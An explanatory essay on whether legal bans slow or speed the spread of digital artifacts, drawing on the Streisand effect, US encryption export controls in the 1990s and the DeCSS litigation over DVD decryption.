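# Do bans on digital artifacts slow or speed their spread?

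## How a ban can slow or speed the spread of a file

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress something makes more people see it. The name comes from a lawsuit over a photograph. Kenneth Adelman, a retired software engineer, had photographed the California coast from a helicopter to document erosion and had put more than 12,000 of the pictures on a public website. Image 3850 showed the singer Barbra Streisand's clifftop house in Malibu, and the site gave her name. In May 2003 she sued him for invasion of privacy, asking for $50 million.

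Adelman's side replied with the website's download counts, which the technology blog Techdirt quoted in *Twenty Years Ago Today* (2023). In the three and a half months before the suit reached him, Image 3850 was downloaded six times, twice by Streisand's own lawyers. The whole site had 14,418 downloads. After the press took up the story, the photograph was downloaded over 420,000 times within a month, according to Jansen and Martin's *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (2015). A judge dismissed the case that December. Streisand was ordered to pay $177,000 for the photographer's legal fees, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Judge Orders Streisand to Pay $177,000 for Photographer's Legal Fees*. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, coined the term "Streisand effect" in January 2005, when a beach resort made a legal threat over a photograph of a urinal.

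The usual retelling leaves out Streisand's complaint, made through her lawyer, that Adelman had named her while tens of thousands of other homeowners stayed anonymous, which Ladron De Guevara reported in *Streisand's invasion of privacy lawsuit washes up*. The before and after figures also don't quite match. The six are downloads through the site's own interface, while the later number is given as downloads in Jansen and Martin, as views in Techdirt, and as visits to the site in Adelman's own remarks to the press, which Howe relays in *"The Streisand Effect" background & history*. Nobody doubts that there was a huge jump, but viewing a web page is different from saving a file, and the difference matters far more for a program or a decryption key than for a picture of a house.

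### What spreads, and how to measure it

A digital artifact is a file or number that anyone can copy perfectly at almost no cost, such as a program, a key, a film, or the weights of an AI model (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model). In *Digital goods and the new economy*, the economist Danny Quah (2003) described digital goods as strings of 0s and 1s and listed how they differ from other goods. Two of these differences matter for bans. Digital goods are nonrival, meaning one person's use takes nothing away from another's, and infinitely expansible, meaning one copy can become any number of copies. Police reduce the supply of contraband when they seize a truckload of it, but seizing a hard drive usually leaves every other copy of a file as good as it was.

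A ban is any legal order or platform rule against publishing, hosting, exporting, accessing or using such an artifact. Bans differ mostly in whom they bind. An injunction binds the people a court names in it. A takedown notice, usually sent under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, is a demand that a host remove material. An export control binds anyone who would send the artifact abroad. A blocking order requires internet providers to stop their customers from connecting to a site, but the files stay on the site. A platform's rule applies only on that platform. Hardly any of these bans affect people who already have a copy of the file.

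Spread has three measures. Availability is whether a determined person can still find a working copy. Reach is how many people know of the artifact or have seen it. Use is how many people run it, watch it or build with it. For a photograph, reach and use are nearly the same, because seeing it is using it. For a program, they can differ by orders of magnitude, since millions may read about it while a few hundred install it. Two people who disagree about whether a ban worked are often both right, because one is judging availability and the other use.

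### How a ban slows spread

The strongest effect of a ban may be that it makes a file take longer to get, since most people will not spend much time looking. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts 2014), a dissertation on Chinese censorship, calls this kind of inconvenience "friction" and opens with the example of Google. In March 2010 Google stopped filtering its results for mainland users and redirected them to its Hong Kong site. The Chinese government blocked that site and slowed Google's other services, so that Gmail answered only about a quarter of requests. People could still get through if they were patient or used a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes traffic around the block. But Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. None of the students Roberts talked to that first summer had downloaded a VPN to keep using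 Google, and many of the young users she interviewed did not know that the government was causing the slowness.

That is a before-and-after figure, and friction may not explain the whole fall. Google had a strong local rival, Baidu, and Roberts mentions the view that Google was losing to it anyway. But Baidu is also part of the explanation, because small inconveniences deter people most when a substitute is easy to reach. A banned file with no substitute should therefore keep more of its users.

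A student who keeps a forbidden program on a laptop runs little legal risk in practice, while a company with a bank account, a registered address and a legal department runs a lot. Mild sanctions seem to have little deterrent effect. Roberts found that Chinese bloggers whose posts had been removed by censors kept writing about the same topics, at about the same pace and in the same tone. Having a post deleted is much milder than being prosecuted, so her result applies more to platform rules than to criminal law.

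Companies' caution matters because most people never look for files and just use whatever came with their phone or subscription. If no manufacturer will risk building a banned program into a product, only people who install software themselves will use it, even if it is freely available for years.

A ban can also remove a project's central host. Search engines and old links point to the project's main page, developers post fixes there, and users warn each other about fakes. A mirror, meaning a copy on another server or network, preserves the files but little of the rest. This loss matters a good deal for software that goes stale within months, but hardly at all for a film, which needs no updates.

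### How a ban speeds spread

The best-known way a ban can speed the spread of its target is by publicizing it, but the publicity can be brief. In September 2022 Cloudflare, a company that shields websites against attacks meant to overload them, withdrew its protection from Kiwi Farms, a forum tied to harassment campaigns. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that worldwide searches for the forum's name rose seven-fold and that traffic to its six main domains doubled the next day. The extra attention fell sharply within a few days, so data from only the first two days would have made the withdrawal look like a plain backfire.

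A ban also signals that the banned file is worth having. *The Streisand effect* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2017) models this as a game in which a star knows whether a picture of her is embarrassing or neutral, and viewers, who don't know, choose how hard to look for it. Censoring the picture makes it harder to find, but it also tells viewers that the picture is probably embarrassing, so they search harder. If all the players reason perfectly, the star never censors a picture that few people would have found had they thought it neutral. Censorship can unexpectedly make discovery more likely when she underestimates how much it reveals. This result fits Streisand's case fairly well, since almost nobody had looked for her picture before she tried to suppress it.

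Resentment is harder to tell apart from curiosity, but Roberts made some progress with an experiment. In the summer of 2013 she gave 150 students at two Beijing universities a page of links to blog posts on four current topics and told them to read what interested them. For some students, the first post they chose on one randomly selected topic led to the standard error page for removed content. Those students were more likely than the others to pick the same topic next, and they opened more posts about it overall. The effect was strongest among students who took the error page for censorship, and it was not statistically significant among those who blamed a technical fault or the blogger. Both groups had missed their article, which suggests that students did not return to the topic merely because they, unlike the comparison group, had not yet read anything on it. The students who encountered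 censorship also became more likely to say that the government should censor less.

Finally, a ban gives people a reason to copy a file right away. Jansen and Martin recount that activists set up hundreds of mirrors when the US government pressed internet companies to cut off WikiLeaks in 2010. People have the same opportunity, with a known deadline, when they can see a ban coming because a court has scheduled a hearing or a legislature has set a date.

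Jansen and Martin argue that whether a ban provokes a backlash or passes unnoticed depends on how well the censor manages outrage. They list five tactics: hiding the censorship, devaluing the target, reinterpreting what happened, using official channels that give an appearance of justice, and intimidating or rewarding the people involved. Streisand could make little use of these. According to Techdirt, she tried to file her suit under seal, which would have hidden it, but failed. Her $50 million claim might have frightened a defendant in private, but because it was public, it only made people angrier.

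The oil and commodities trader Trafigura got further in 2009, when it obtained a British court order barring The Guardian from reporting a question asked in Parliament and even from mentioning the order. The Guardian reported that there was something it could not report, Twitter users worked out what it was overnight, and Trafigura gave up by midday. Jansen and Martin cite Echelon, a surveillance program run by the United States and four allies, as an example of the opposite outcome. An investigator's detailed book about it had been available since 1996, but most of the public knew nothing of such programs until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

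The first tactic, concealment, is possible for only some bans on files. The public may never learn of a takedown notice sent to a single host, but legislators who pass a statute or plaintiffs who sue a popular project have to state publicly what they want to forbid.

### A simple model

A toy model, offered as an illustration with invented numbers, shows how the two sets of forces combine. Start with

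users = people aware × share of them who obtain it.

A ban affects both how many people know about a file and what share of them obtain it. Publicity from the ban multiplies the number who know by some factor m, while added difficulty and risk multiply the share who obtain it by some factor f. The number of users is therefore multiplied by m × f, and the ban backfires if m × f is above 1.

| | Obscure file | Famous file |
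|---|---|---|
| People aware before the ban | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Share who obtain it | 20% | 20% |
| Users before | 200 | 2 million |
| m (change in awareness) | 50 | 1.05 |
| f (change in the share) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| People aware after | 50,000 | 10.5 million |
| Share who obtain it after | 5% | 5% |
| Users after | 2,500 | 525,000 |

Each ban cuts the share of people aware of the file who obtain it by three quarters, but the obscure file's users still increase twelve-fold, while the famous file loses about 74% of its users. With f at 0.25, a ban backfires if awareness more than quadruples. One post on a popular forum could do that for the obscure file, by raising the number of people who know about it from 1,000 to a little over 4,000. For the famous file, more than 40 million people would have to know about it, and most of those inclined to care have already heard of it.

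The model is crude. Apart from f, it treats the newcomers like the old audience, although people who learn of a program from a headline are probably less likely to install it than people who sought it out. It also includes the signal and the resentment in f, which they raise while friction lowers it. With enough of both, f could rise above 1. Finally, the model doesn't account for time. If awareness spikes for a week, as it did with Kiwi Farms, while the friction lasts for years, the same ban can backfire in its first month and succeed over its first year.

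If the worry is what a single capable person might do with the file, availability is a better measure than the number of users. In that case, a fall from 2 million users to 525,000 is not much comfort.

### Why erasure fails once copies are many

Availability is also the hardest of the three to reduce. If 500 copies of a file exist and an enforcer removes each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of removing them all is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. On average five copies survive, and any one of them can be used to make 500 more. The enforcer would need a success rate of about 99.86% per copy to have an even chance of erasing the file completely. With only ten copies, a 99% success rate would give about a 90% chance of removing them all, so an enforcer is much more likely to succeed by acting early, while few copies exist.

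Librarians make many copies of a file to keep it from being lost. In *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems*, Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues called lossless copying the fundamental attribute that distinguishes digital information from analog, and replication the most basic strategy for preserving it. Their system at Stanford is called LOCKSS, for "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe". Each participating library keeps its own copy, so a given item has from 6 to 80 or more. If a library can't find enough other copies, the system advises its operator to have more made.

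They also explain that reliability estimates of this kind assume copies fail independently, and that even small correlations between failures can make the estimates "wildly optimistic". An enforcer can exploit those correlations. If the 500 copies are all forks (users' own copies of a code repository, linked to the original on the hosting site), one notice to that site may remove them all. The LOCKSS design guards against correlated failures by putting each copy under a separate administrator, so that no single password could compromise them all. Copies of a banned file on servers in several countries, on file-sharing networks and on private disks have much the same protection, though nobody planned it.

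But the copies that survive a ban may be hard to find. A file with five copies left on obscure servers is technically still available, but few people may use it.

### Two traps in the evidence

No one keeps a list of bans that worked, and a file that disappears after one letter to one host makes no news, so the famous cases are the failures. Jansen and Martin acknowledge this problem in their own subject, writing that looking only at instances of the Streisand effect leaves "no control group" and that outsiders never hear about the most successful censorship. They try to get around this by including cases in which secrecy held for years, such as the CIA's plot with the mafia to kill Fidel Castro, which stayed deniable for some 15 years. However, those cases also became public eventually.

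The other mistake is to assume that a ban caused the spread that followed it. Streisand's photograph is persuasive evidence because it had been downloaded only six times in three and a half months, so it was clearly not about to take off by itself. Most files are banned because they are already spreading, and such files usually keep spreading for a while whatever a court does. Interest in almost anything new also peaks and fades, so a ban that lands near the peak will seem to have caused a decline that would have happened anyway. Judging a ban's effect in either case requires the counterfactual, which is how the file would have spread without the ban.

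The standard way to estimate a ban's effect is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group subject to the ban with the change over the same period in a similar group that was not. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect, provided that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 165 bans of 101 influencers, comparing those already banned with those banned later. It estimated that after twelve months the bans had cut Google searches for the influencers by 63% and views of their Wikipedia pages by 43%. In the model's terms, m was well below 1, meaning that the bans lowered awareness as well as access. The result may not carry over to programs or keys, which,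 unlike influencers, don't depend on new posts to stay in view.

Books are closer to files in that respect, and banning them had the opposite effect. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, followed the 25 titles that US schools and libraries banned most often and found that circulation rose 12% relative to comparable books. Lesser-known authors accounted for the entire increase, which matches the model's results for obscure and famous files. The bans were local, and readers elsewhere could still borrow the books, so f stayed near 1 and a modest rise in awareness was enough to increase circulation. The researchers caution that a national ban might have had a different effect.

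Measurements of how often bans backfire come from settings with dozens of similar targets that were banned at different times. Most of the best-known bans on digital artifacts covered one program or one key and took effect everywhere at once, so there was no nearly identical unbanned file to compare. To estimate how the file would have spread without the ban, researchers have to look at how it was spreading beforehand and what happened to its closest substitutes.

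## Encryption software under United States export controls, 1991–2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies were long its main users, and American law still treated it as a government and military matter in 1991, when any home computer could do it well. The Arms Export Control Act let the president draw up a list of "defense articles" that nobody could export without a license. The State Department kept this list, the United States Munitions List, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It covered tanks, body armor and radar, and its Category XIII included software that could keep information secret.

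The ban applied only to exporting encryption software without a license. Americans could write, sell and use any encryption at home. Officials said the rule protected the National Security Agency's (NSA) ability to intercept foreign communications. The agency's deputy director, William Crowell, told a federal court that the spread of cryptographic products would make it easier for foreign targets to deny the NSA access to their communications.

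An exporter unsure whether a product was on the U.S. Munitions List sent the State Department a "commodity jurisdiction request". If the department decided the product was a munition, the exporter needed a license, which was hard to get for strong encryption. Otherwise the product fell under the Commerce Department's milder rules. The Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing the classification.

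Before 1996, the munitions list covered encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying every key.

### PGP goes abroad

Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. It used public-key cryptography, in which each person publishes one key that others use to encrypt messages to them and keeps a matching private key to decrypt those messages. Two strangers can therefore write to each other securely without first agreeing on a secret.

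Zimmermann hurried to release PGP because Senate Bill 266 contained a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should give the government a way to read encrypted traffic. In a sworn statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he said he wanted Americans to have cryptography "before it became illegal to use it". He gave PGP away so that it would spread widely. The resolution failed soon after the release, but the prospect of a restriction had already brought the program out sooner.

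On June 5, 1991, Zimmermann sent PGP 1.0 to friends to upload, according to his *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001). Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider accessible to political activists worldwide. Kelly Goen put it on dial-up bulletin boards and on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". The tag was only advisory and had little effect on how Usenet distributed the program, though Zimmermann had thought it controlled where the posting went. Volunteers in several countries offered to improve PGP and adapt it for other computers. By September 1992, they had helped him release PGP 2.0 in about ten languages.

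US Customs agents visited Philip Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask about the "export" of PGP, and he became the main target of a grand jury investigation, according to Reason's *Code Blues* (1994). In November 1994, customs officers detained and questioned him at Dulles airport on his way home from a speaking tour and, according to his declaration, refused him a lawyer. A federal prosecutor in San Jose announced on January 11, 1996, that he was dropping the investigation, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). It was still unsettled whether putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it.

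Zimmermann has always maintained that the case helped PGP. In his *Author's preface to the book* (1995), he wrote that its "forbidden" flavor had given it "an extra popularity kick". The case did get a lot of press, but PGP was already spreading quickly. The ten-language release came five months before the Customs visit, and Zimmermann himself described a "feeding frenzy" from the start. Without download counts from before and after the visit, no one can say how much the case added.

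Accounts of Zimmermann's intentions also differ. During the investigation, his lawyer argued in *Dubois' correspondence* that Zimmermann had meant PGP for people in the United States and that the measures to keep it there had proved ineffective. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), Zimmermann wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread worldwide but couldn't say so at the time because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent.

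### The same code on paper and on disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code (the human-readable text) of several encryption programs. The department answered within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition. He appealed twice, and the State Department (1995) gave its final refusal in June 1995, fifteen months after he had asked about the disk.

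Other protesters made the same point with less effort. In 1995 Adam Back, a British cryptographer, implemented RSA, a well-known public-key encryption method, in a few lines of the programming language Perl. People added the lines to their email signatures and wore them on T-shirts labeled as munitions.

PGP's supporters used the book exemption as a way to export its source code. In March 1995, MIT Press published the full source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read. The publisher had asked the State Department in January to confirm that the book could be exported freely. It wrote again to say it would publish unless it heard back within ten days, and it received no reply. Zimmermann heard informally that the three agencies involved couldn't agree on an answer.

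In 1997, activists bought the PGP 5 source code in print, 12 volumes totaling 6,000 pages, and took it to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Scanners misread characters, so each page carried error-correcting code, and Lucky Green (1997) appealed on the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for privacy activists, for proofreaders outside the United States. Each would get 100 pages, which implies about 60 volunteers to check the full set once. In the memoir *The History of Code is Free Speech*, a participant recalls packing a boxed copy of a PGP source code book for Green to send by FedEx. Commerce Department officials opened an investigation soon after the shipping slip appeared on a Swedish website.

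Yet an unlicensed copy of PGP 5 was already on a server in the Netherlands before the volunteers finished scanning, so their work made the software almost no easier to get. It did produce a copy with a clean legal history, which a university or company could host without much worry.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey held that the law barred him from reviewing the disk's classification. He was willing to assume that source code was protected speech, but found that the government was regulating the disk for what it could do rather than for the ideas on it. Such a rule only has to serve an important interest without restricting more speech than necessary.

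Karn's best practical argument was that the same programs were already available abroad, in print and on the internet. Richey called that a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and declined to look into it. He added that without the restriction, foreign intelligence targets could get more cryptographic products. Karn had conceded that getting the code from the book took more time and effort than using the disk, and Richey thought this reason enough to treat the book and the disk differently.

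Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over the export rules was more successful, for a while. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a one-way hash function into an encryption system. A hash function converts any input into a short, fixed-length output, and a one-way hash function makes it infeasible to recover the input from the output. The export rules did not restrict such functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that the distinction between them and encryption was absurd. The State Department told him that he needed a license to export the code, his instructions in English and his academic paper, but it dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued.

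While that suit was going on, the government moved nonmilitary encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Zimmermann's case had left open whether posting encryption software on the internet was an export. Under the new rules it was, unless the poster took steps to keep foreigners from accessing the software. Printed code stayed exempt, but the government reserved the right to control print that was easy to scan.

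In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as economists use graphs. The licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that people had to get official permission before they published. Officials could refuse whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests". They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review a refusal. Fletcher expressly left open whether object code, the translated form that a computer runs, deserved the same protection.

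This opinion, often cited as the ruling that established code as speech, was in force for less than five months. In September the court decided to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the opinion. The government then changed the rules again before the rehearing could take place. The case went back to the trial court, which ended it in 2003 by finding that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a legal commentary, attributes this outcome to the government's habit of easing rules whenever they seemed about to be struck down, and to its promises not to prosecute.

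Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won the only lasting ruling in the three lawsuits over the export controls. He wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a license, though a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code did not. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Boyce Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He added that national security can outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider under the newly loosened rules. Courts were already hearing the same argument about programs for unlocking DVDs. None of the three lawsuits ended the export controls.

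### Weak encryption by default

PGP users had sought out the program, but most people who used encryption in the 1990s got it with their web browser. The controls restricted browsers much more than PGP, because the browser companies had offices and could not ignore them.

Netscape's browser used SSL, a protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. To satisfy the export rules, SSL had a weak mode that sent 88 bits of its 128-bit key in the clear, leaving 40 secret. Netscape gave the full-strength edition of its browser to people who confirmed that they were in North America. Everyone else got the weak edition, as did many Americans, because it was less trouble to download. The international edition of Lotus Notes used 64-bit keys but encrypted 24 of the bits so that the NSA could read them, which left the agency only 40 to guess.

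In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked on PGP, published a recording of an export-grade Netscape session and challenged people to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, announced in *SSL challenge -- broken* that he had found the key in 8 days by trying possible keys one after another on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The 40-bit key had about 1.1 trillion possible values, and he had tried a little over half of them. His machines averaged 850,000 keys a second, according to Richard Clayton's survey of such searches. A rival group finished at almost the same time, although it had started in the wrong half of the range and had to try 99.6% of the keys. The person who forwarded Doligez's announcement to a mailing list noted that Wells Fargo had just started letting customers manage their accounts through Netscape.

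At that speed, finding a 56-bit key, which has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, would have taken about 1,400 years, and finding a 128-bit key would have taken far longer than the age of the universe. Netscape had said that breaking one session would cost at least $10,000 in computing time. In January 1996, MIT undergraduate Andrew Twyman broke one on a single $83,000 computer, at an estimated $584 per session.

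From late 1996 the Commerce Department let companies export products with 56-bit encryption if they submitted plans to build in key recovery, a way for someone other than the user to get the key. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

Foreign companies took advantage of the controls. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold a product that routed an export browser's traffic through its own 128-bit software. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and within four years it had half of Europe's internet banking market, according to an advisory committee to the Commerce Department in 1998. This displacement extended beyond encryption, which accounted for at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue and had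 mainly helped the company win customers.

The most thorough count of encryption products made outside the United States is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues at George Washington University and Network Associates. They found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, meaning well-known methods with keys longer than 56 bits. On average, the foreign products were about as good as American ones. Some foreign firms' websites warned customers that American products came with red tape and weak keys.

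The count has weaknesses. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and Network Associates sold PGP. Some of the growth may also come from better searching. Mexico's total rose from one to six because the researchers discovered a company founded in 1996, before the previous count closed. More important, the count doesn't measure how many people used the products. Only about a fifth of them met the survey's test of strength. Check Point, an Israeli firm on the list, also sold weak exportable modes alongside its strong ones, so American rules weren't the only ones that affected what firms sold.

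In a joint 1996 study, which Hoffman and colleagues summarize, the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated the world market. They also conceded that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving security in general-purpose software. Together, the two studies suggest that customers who looked for foreign alternatives could find plenty, but that most people stayed with the big American programs and got whatever encryption the controls allowed.

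### The end of the controls, and what they left behind

In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of encryption software of any key length to individuals, companies and other non-government users. It still barred exports to countries on the State Department's terrorism list and kept some review requirements. The Commerce Department also announced that foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed an export license to work on encryption in the United States (USIA, 2000). In October the bureau ended both a 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private customers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

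Several things had pushed in this direction. The courts might well have struck down the old rules, software companies were complaining about lost sales, and committees of both houses of Congress had reported bills on the subject, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records. It is hard to say how much each mattered. PGP had been easily available abroad for more than eight years by then, so its availability cannot have been enough on its own.

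Browser makers now shipped strong encryption everywhere, but the weak modes stayed in the software because old browsers abroad still needed them, and afterwards hardly anyone had a reason to remove them. In March 2015, *A Messy State of the Union*, by Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, described FREAK, an attack that exploited these modes. An attacker between a browser and a website changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. If the server still supported that mode, it replied with a 512-bit RSA key. The browser had not requested such a key, but a bug made Safari, Android's browser and several others accept it. The attacker could then factor a 512-bit number to find the private key and read the session. In 2015 the factoring took well under a day and cost about $100 in rented computing. Many servers reused the same export key until they were restarted, so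 factoring one key could expose many sessions. Scans found that more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still offered the old mode.

Logjam followed in May, described in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues. It applied the same trick to Diffie–Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. This time the attack didn't depend on a browser bug. The server's signed reply didn't indicate whether it belonged to the export mode, so the browser couldn't detect that someone had forced it to use weak numbers. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of preparatory computing on that prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. About 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

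Researchers demonstrated both, and no large-scale criminal use is known. But they put American users of American websites at risk, fifteen years after the government dropped a rule that was supposed to weaken only foreigners' encryption.

### Did the controls delay everyday encryption?

When prosecutors dropped the PGP case, some critics told the Los Angeles Times (*Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*) that the law was unenforceable, since the technology already circulated worldwide and anyone could mail the same code abroad in print. Officials mostly made a different argument. Crowell worried about how far encryption would spread among the people the NSA listened to, and a retired NSA official, Robert Morris Sr., later told Zimmermann that the agency had worried about PGP's source code teaching many others to build strong encryption. A single copy in Moscow shows that the controls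 could not keep PGP in the United States, but they may still have slowed others down. Outsiders can't check whether the controls preserved much useful intelligence, though a careful target could download PGP.

Many privacy advocates also claim that the controls held back encryption for ordinary people by years. This looks right for strong encryption in browsers outside North America. The export and domestic editions of Netscape were much the same program with different key lengths, and a user would hardly have noticed the difference, so neither technical difficulty nor lack of demand can explain why foreigners had the weaker one. The delay was about five years, from the first SSL browsers to the January 2000 rule. It was somewhat shorter for online banking, because from 1997 the government let export browsers switch to 128-bit keys when they connected to approved banks.

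The claim is much weaker for encryption in general. According to Mozilla, the share of Firefox page loads that were encrypted did not reach half until early 2017, seventeen years after the controls ended. Certificates cost money, encryption used to slow servers down, and most site owners saw no need for it. Companies might have built encryption into more products in the 1990s if they could have sold one version everywhere, and those habits might have stuck. The Commerce Department and NSA study gives that idea some support, but nobody has measured the effect.

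Email is the hardest case for the advocates. Strong PGP was legal in the United States throughout the 1990s, but few Americans used it, most likely because it was difficult to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave twelve people PGP 5.0 and 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message. Only a third managed it, and three sent the secret unencrypted by mistake. Americans are an imperfect comparison group, because a company that left encryption out of its worldwide email program left it out for Americans too. But email programs later added S/MIME, a standard that does much the same job as PGP, and the use of encrypted email changed little.

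*27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) examined the email of 37,089 people at one university, mostly from years when no export rule prevented them from using encryption. Only 0.06% of the messages were encrypted. Even between people who had already exchanged S/MIME certificates, the most awkward step, only about 3% were encrypted.

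## DVD and HD DVD decryption secrets, 1999–2007

Film studios hesitated to sell films in digital form for fear of piracy, but they went ahead in 1997, once the electronics industry had given them an encryption system, the Content Scramble System (CSS). Every DVD player held secret keys for unscrambling discs, and by August 2000 more than five million American households owned a player, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). Outsiders broke CSS in 1999 and its high-definition successor in 2007. Both times the industry used the law to try to get the secret off the internet, first a program and then a 16-byte number.

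### How CSS worked and how it broke

A "title key" scrambled the picture and sound of a film. The disc stored the title key encrypted with a "disc key", and stored the disc key in about 400 encrypted versions, each of which opened with a different player key. Manufacturers paid a licensing body, later the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), about $9,200 for their player keys, and promised to keep the keys secret and not to build machines that copied films. A player used its own key to decrypt the disc key, the disc key to decrypt the title key, and the title key to unscramble the film.

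This arrangement let any licensed player open any disc, so anyone who learned one player key could open every disc on sale. The designers had planned for a few leaks. They could leave the leaked key's version of the disc key off future discs, so that the leaked key would open only old ones.

In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms took apart a licensed DVD player program for Windows. Its maker, Xing Technology, had left the player key unencrypted in the program, according to *Digital Rights Management Systems*, a student paper. The three used what they found to write DeCSS, a Windows program that decrypted a disc and saved the film as an ordinary file. Johansen posted the ready-to-run version on October 6, and the source code was online by about October 25. He said he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating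 system that had no licensed player. A New York judge doubted this because DeCSS ran only on Windows, but Linux users had been asking for such a program.

On November 8, Frank Stevenson, a programmer who had studied the source code, published *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (1999). CSS keys had only the 40 bits that American export rules allowed, and Stevenson found weaknesses that cut the work of recovering a disc key to about 34 million steps, which took a home computer less than 18 seconds. His method needed no player key, so dropping Xing's key from new discs would not have protected them. It also made it possible to work out all the other player keys, which the industry could not drop without making every DVD player in the world unable to play new films.

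### The lawsuits over DeCSS

The studios' lawyers learned of DeCSS on October 25. Between November 4 and November 23 they sent 66 letters to website operators and hosting companies, and about 25 of the sites came down, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). On December 27 DVD CCA sued the operators of every site it could identify. It told the court that at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries had posted DeCSS or linked to it, and that about 93 of them still did.

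The lawsuit gave people a reason to make more copies. The next day, opponents at the courthouse handed out disks and fliers that supposedly contained the code. Others printed parts of it on T-shirts or ran contests for the best way to spread it. Some programmers had expected a ban before the lawsuit. In July 1999, a commenter on Slashdot, a news site for programmers, warned that DVD decryption code might be illegal and advised people to download it and spread it widely while they could.

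Eight studios sued in New York in January 2000 under the DMCA, which forbids offering the public a tool designed mainly to get around technical protection on copyrighted works. The main defendant was Eric Corley, publisher of *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, whose website had carried DeCSS since November. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to stop posting it. Corley obeyed but kept a list of links to other sites offering the program and urged readers to put up more mirrors. By July the list had nearly 500 entries.

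The rise from 118 pages to nearly 500 does not by itself show a backfire, because the two figures count different things. DVD CCA's total included pages that only linked to the program. Corley, a campaigner, listed sites that purportedly had it, and the court established only that some of those copies worked. DeCSS had also gone from one website to at least 118 pages in under three months, before any judge had ruled. The injunction probably added mirrors, since Corley was asking for them, but there are no download figures to show whether it added users.

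Kaplan ruled for the studios after a trial. He accepted, as the court had in Junger's encryption case, that code is a form of speech, but he held that Congress was regulating what DeCSS did and not what it expressed. He compared DeCSS to a disease that people catch from each other, where finding the first patient accomplishes little, because everyone who received the program could pass on a perfect copy. He compared a printing press that turns out pirated books to a poisoned well, which can be closed to end the outbreak.

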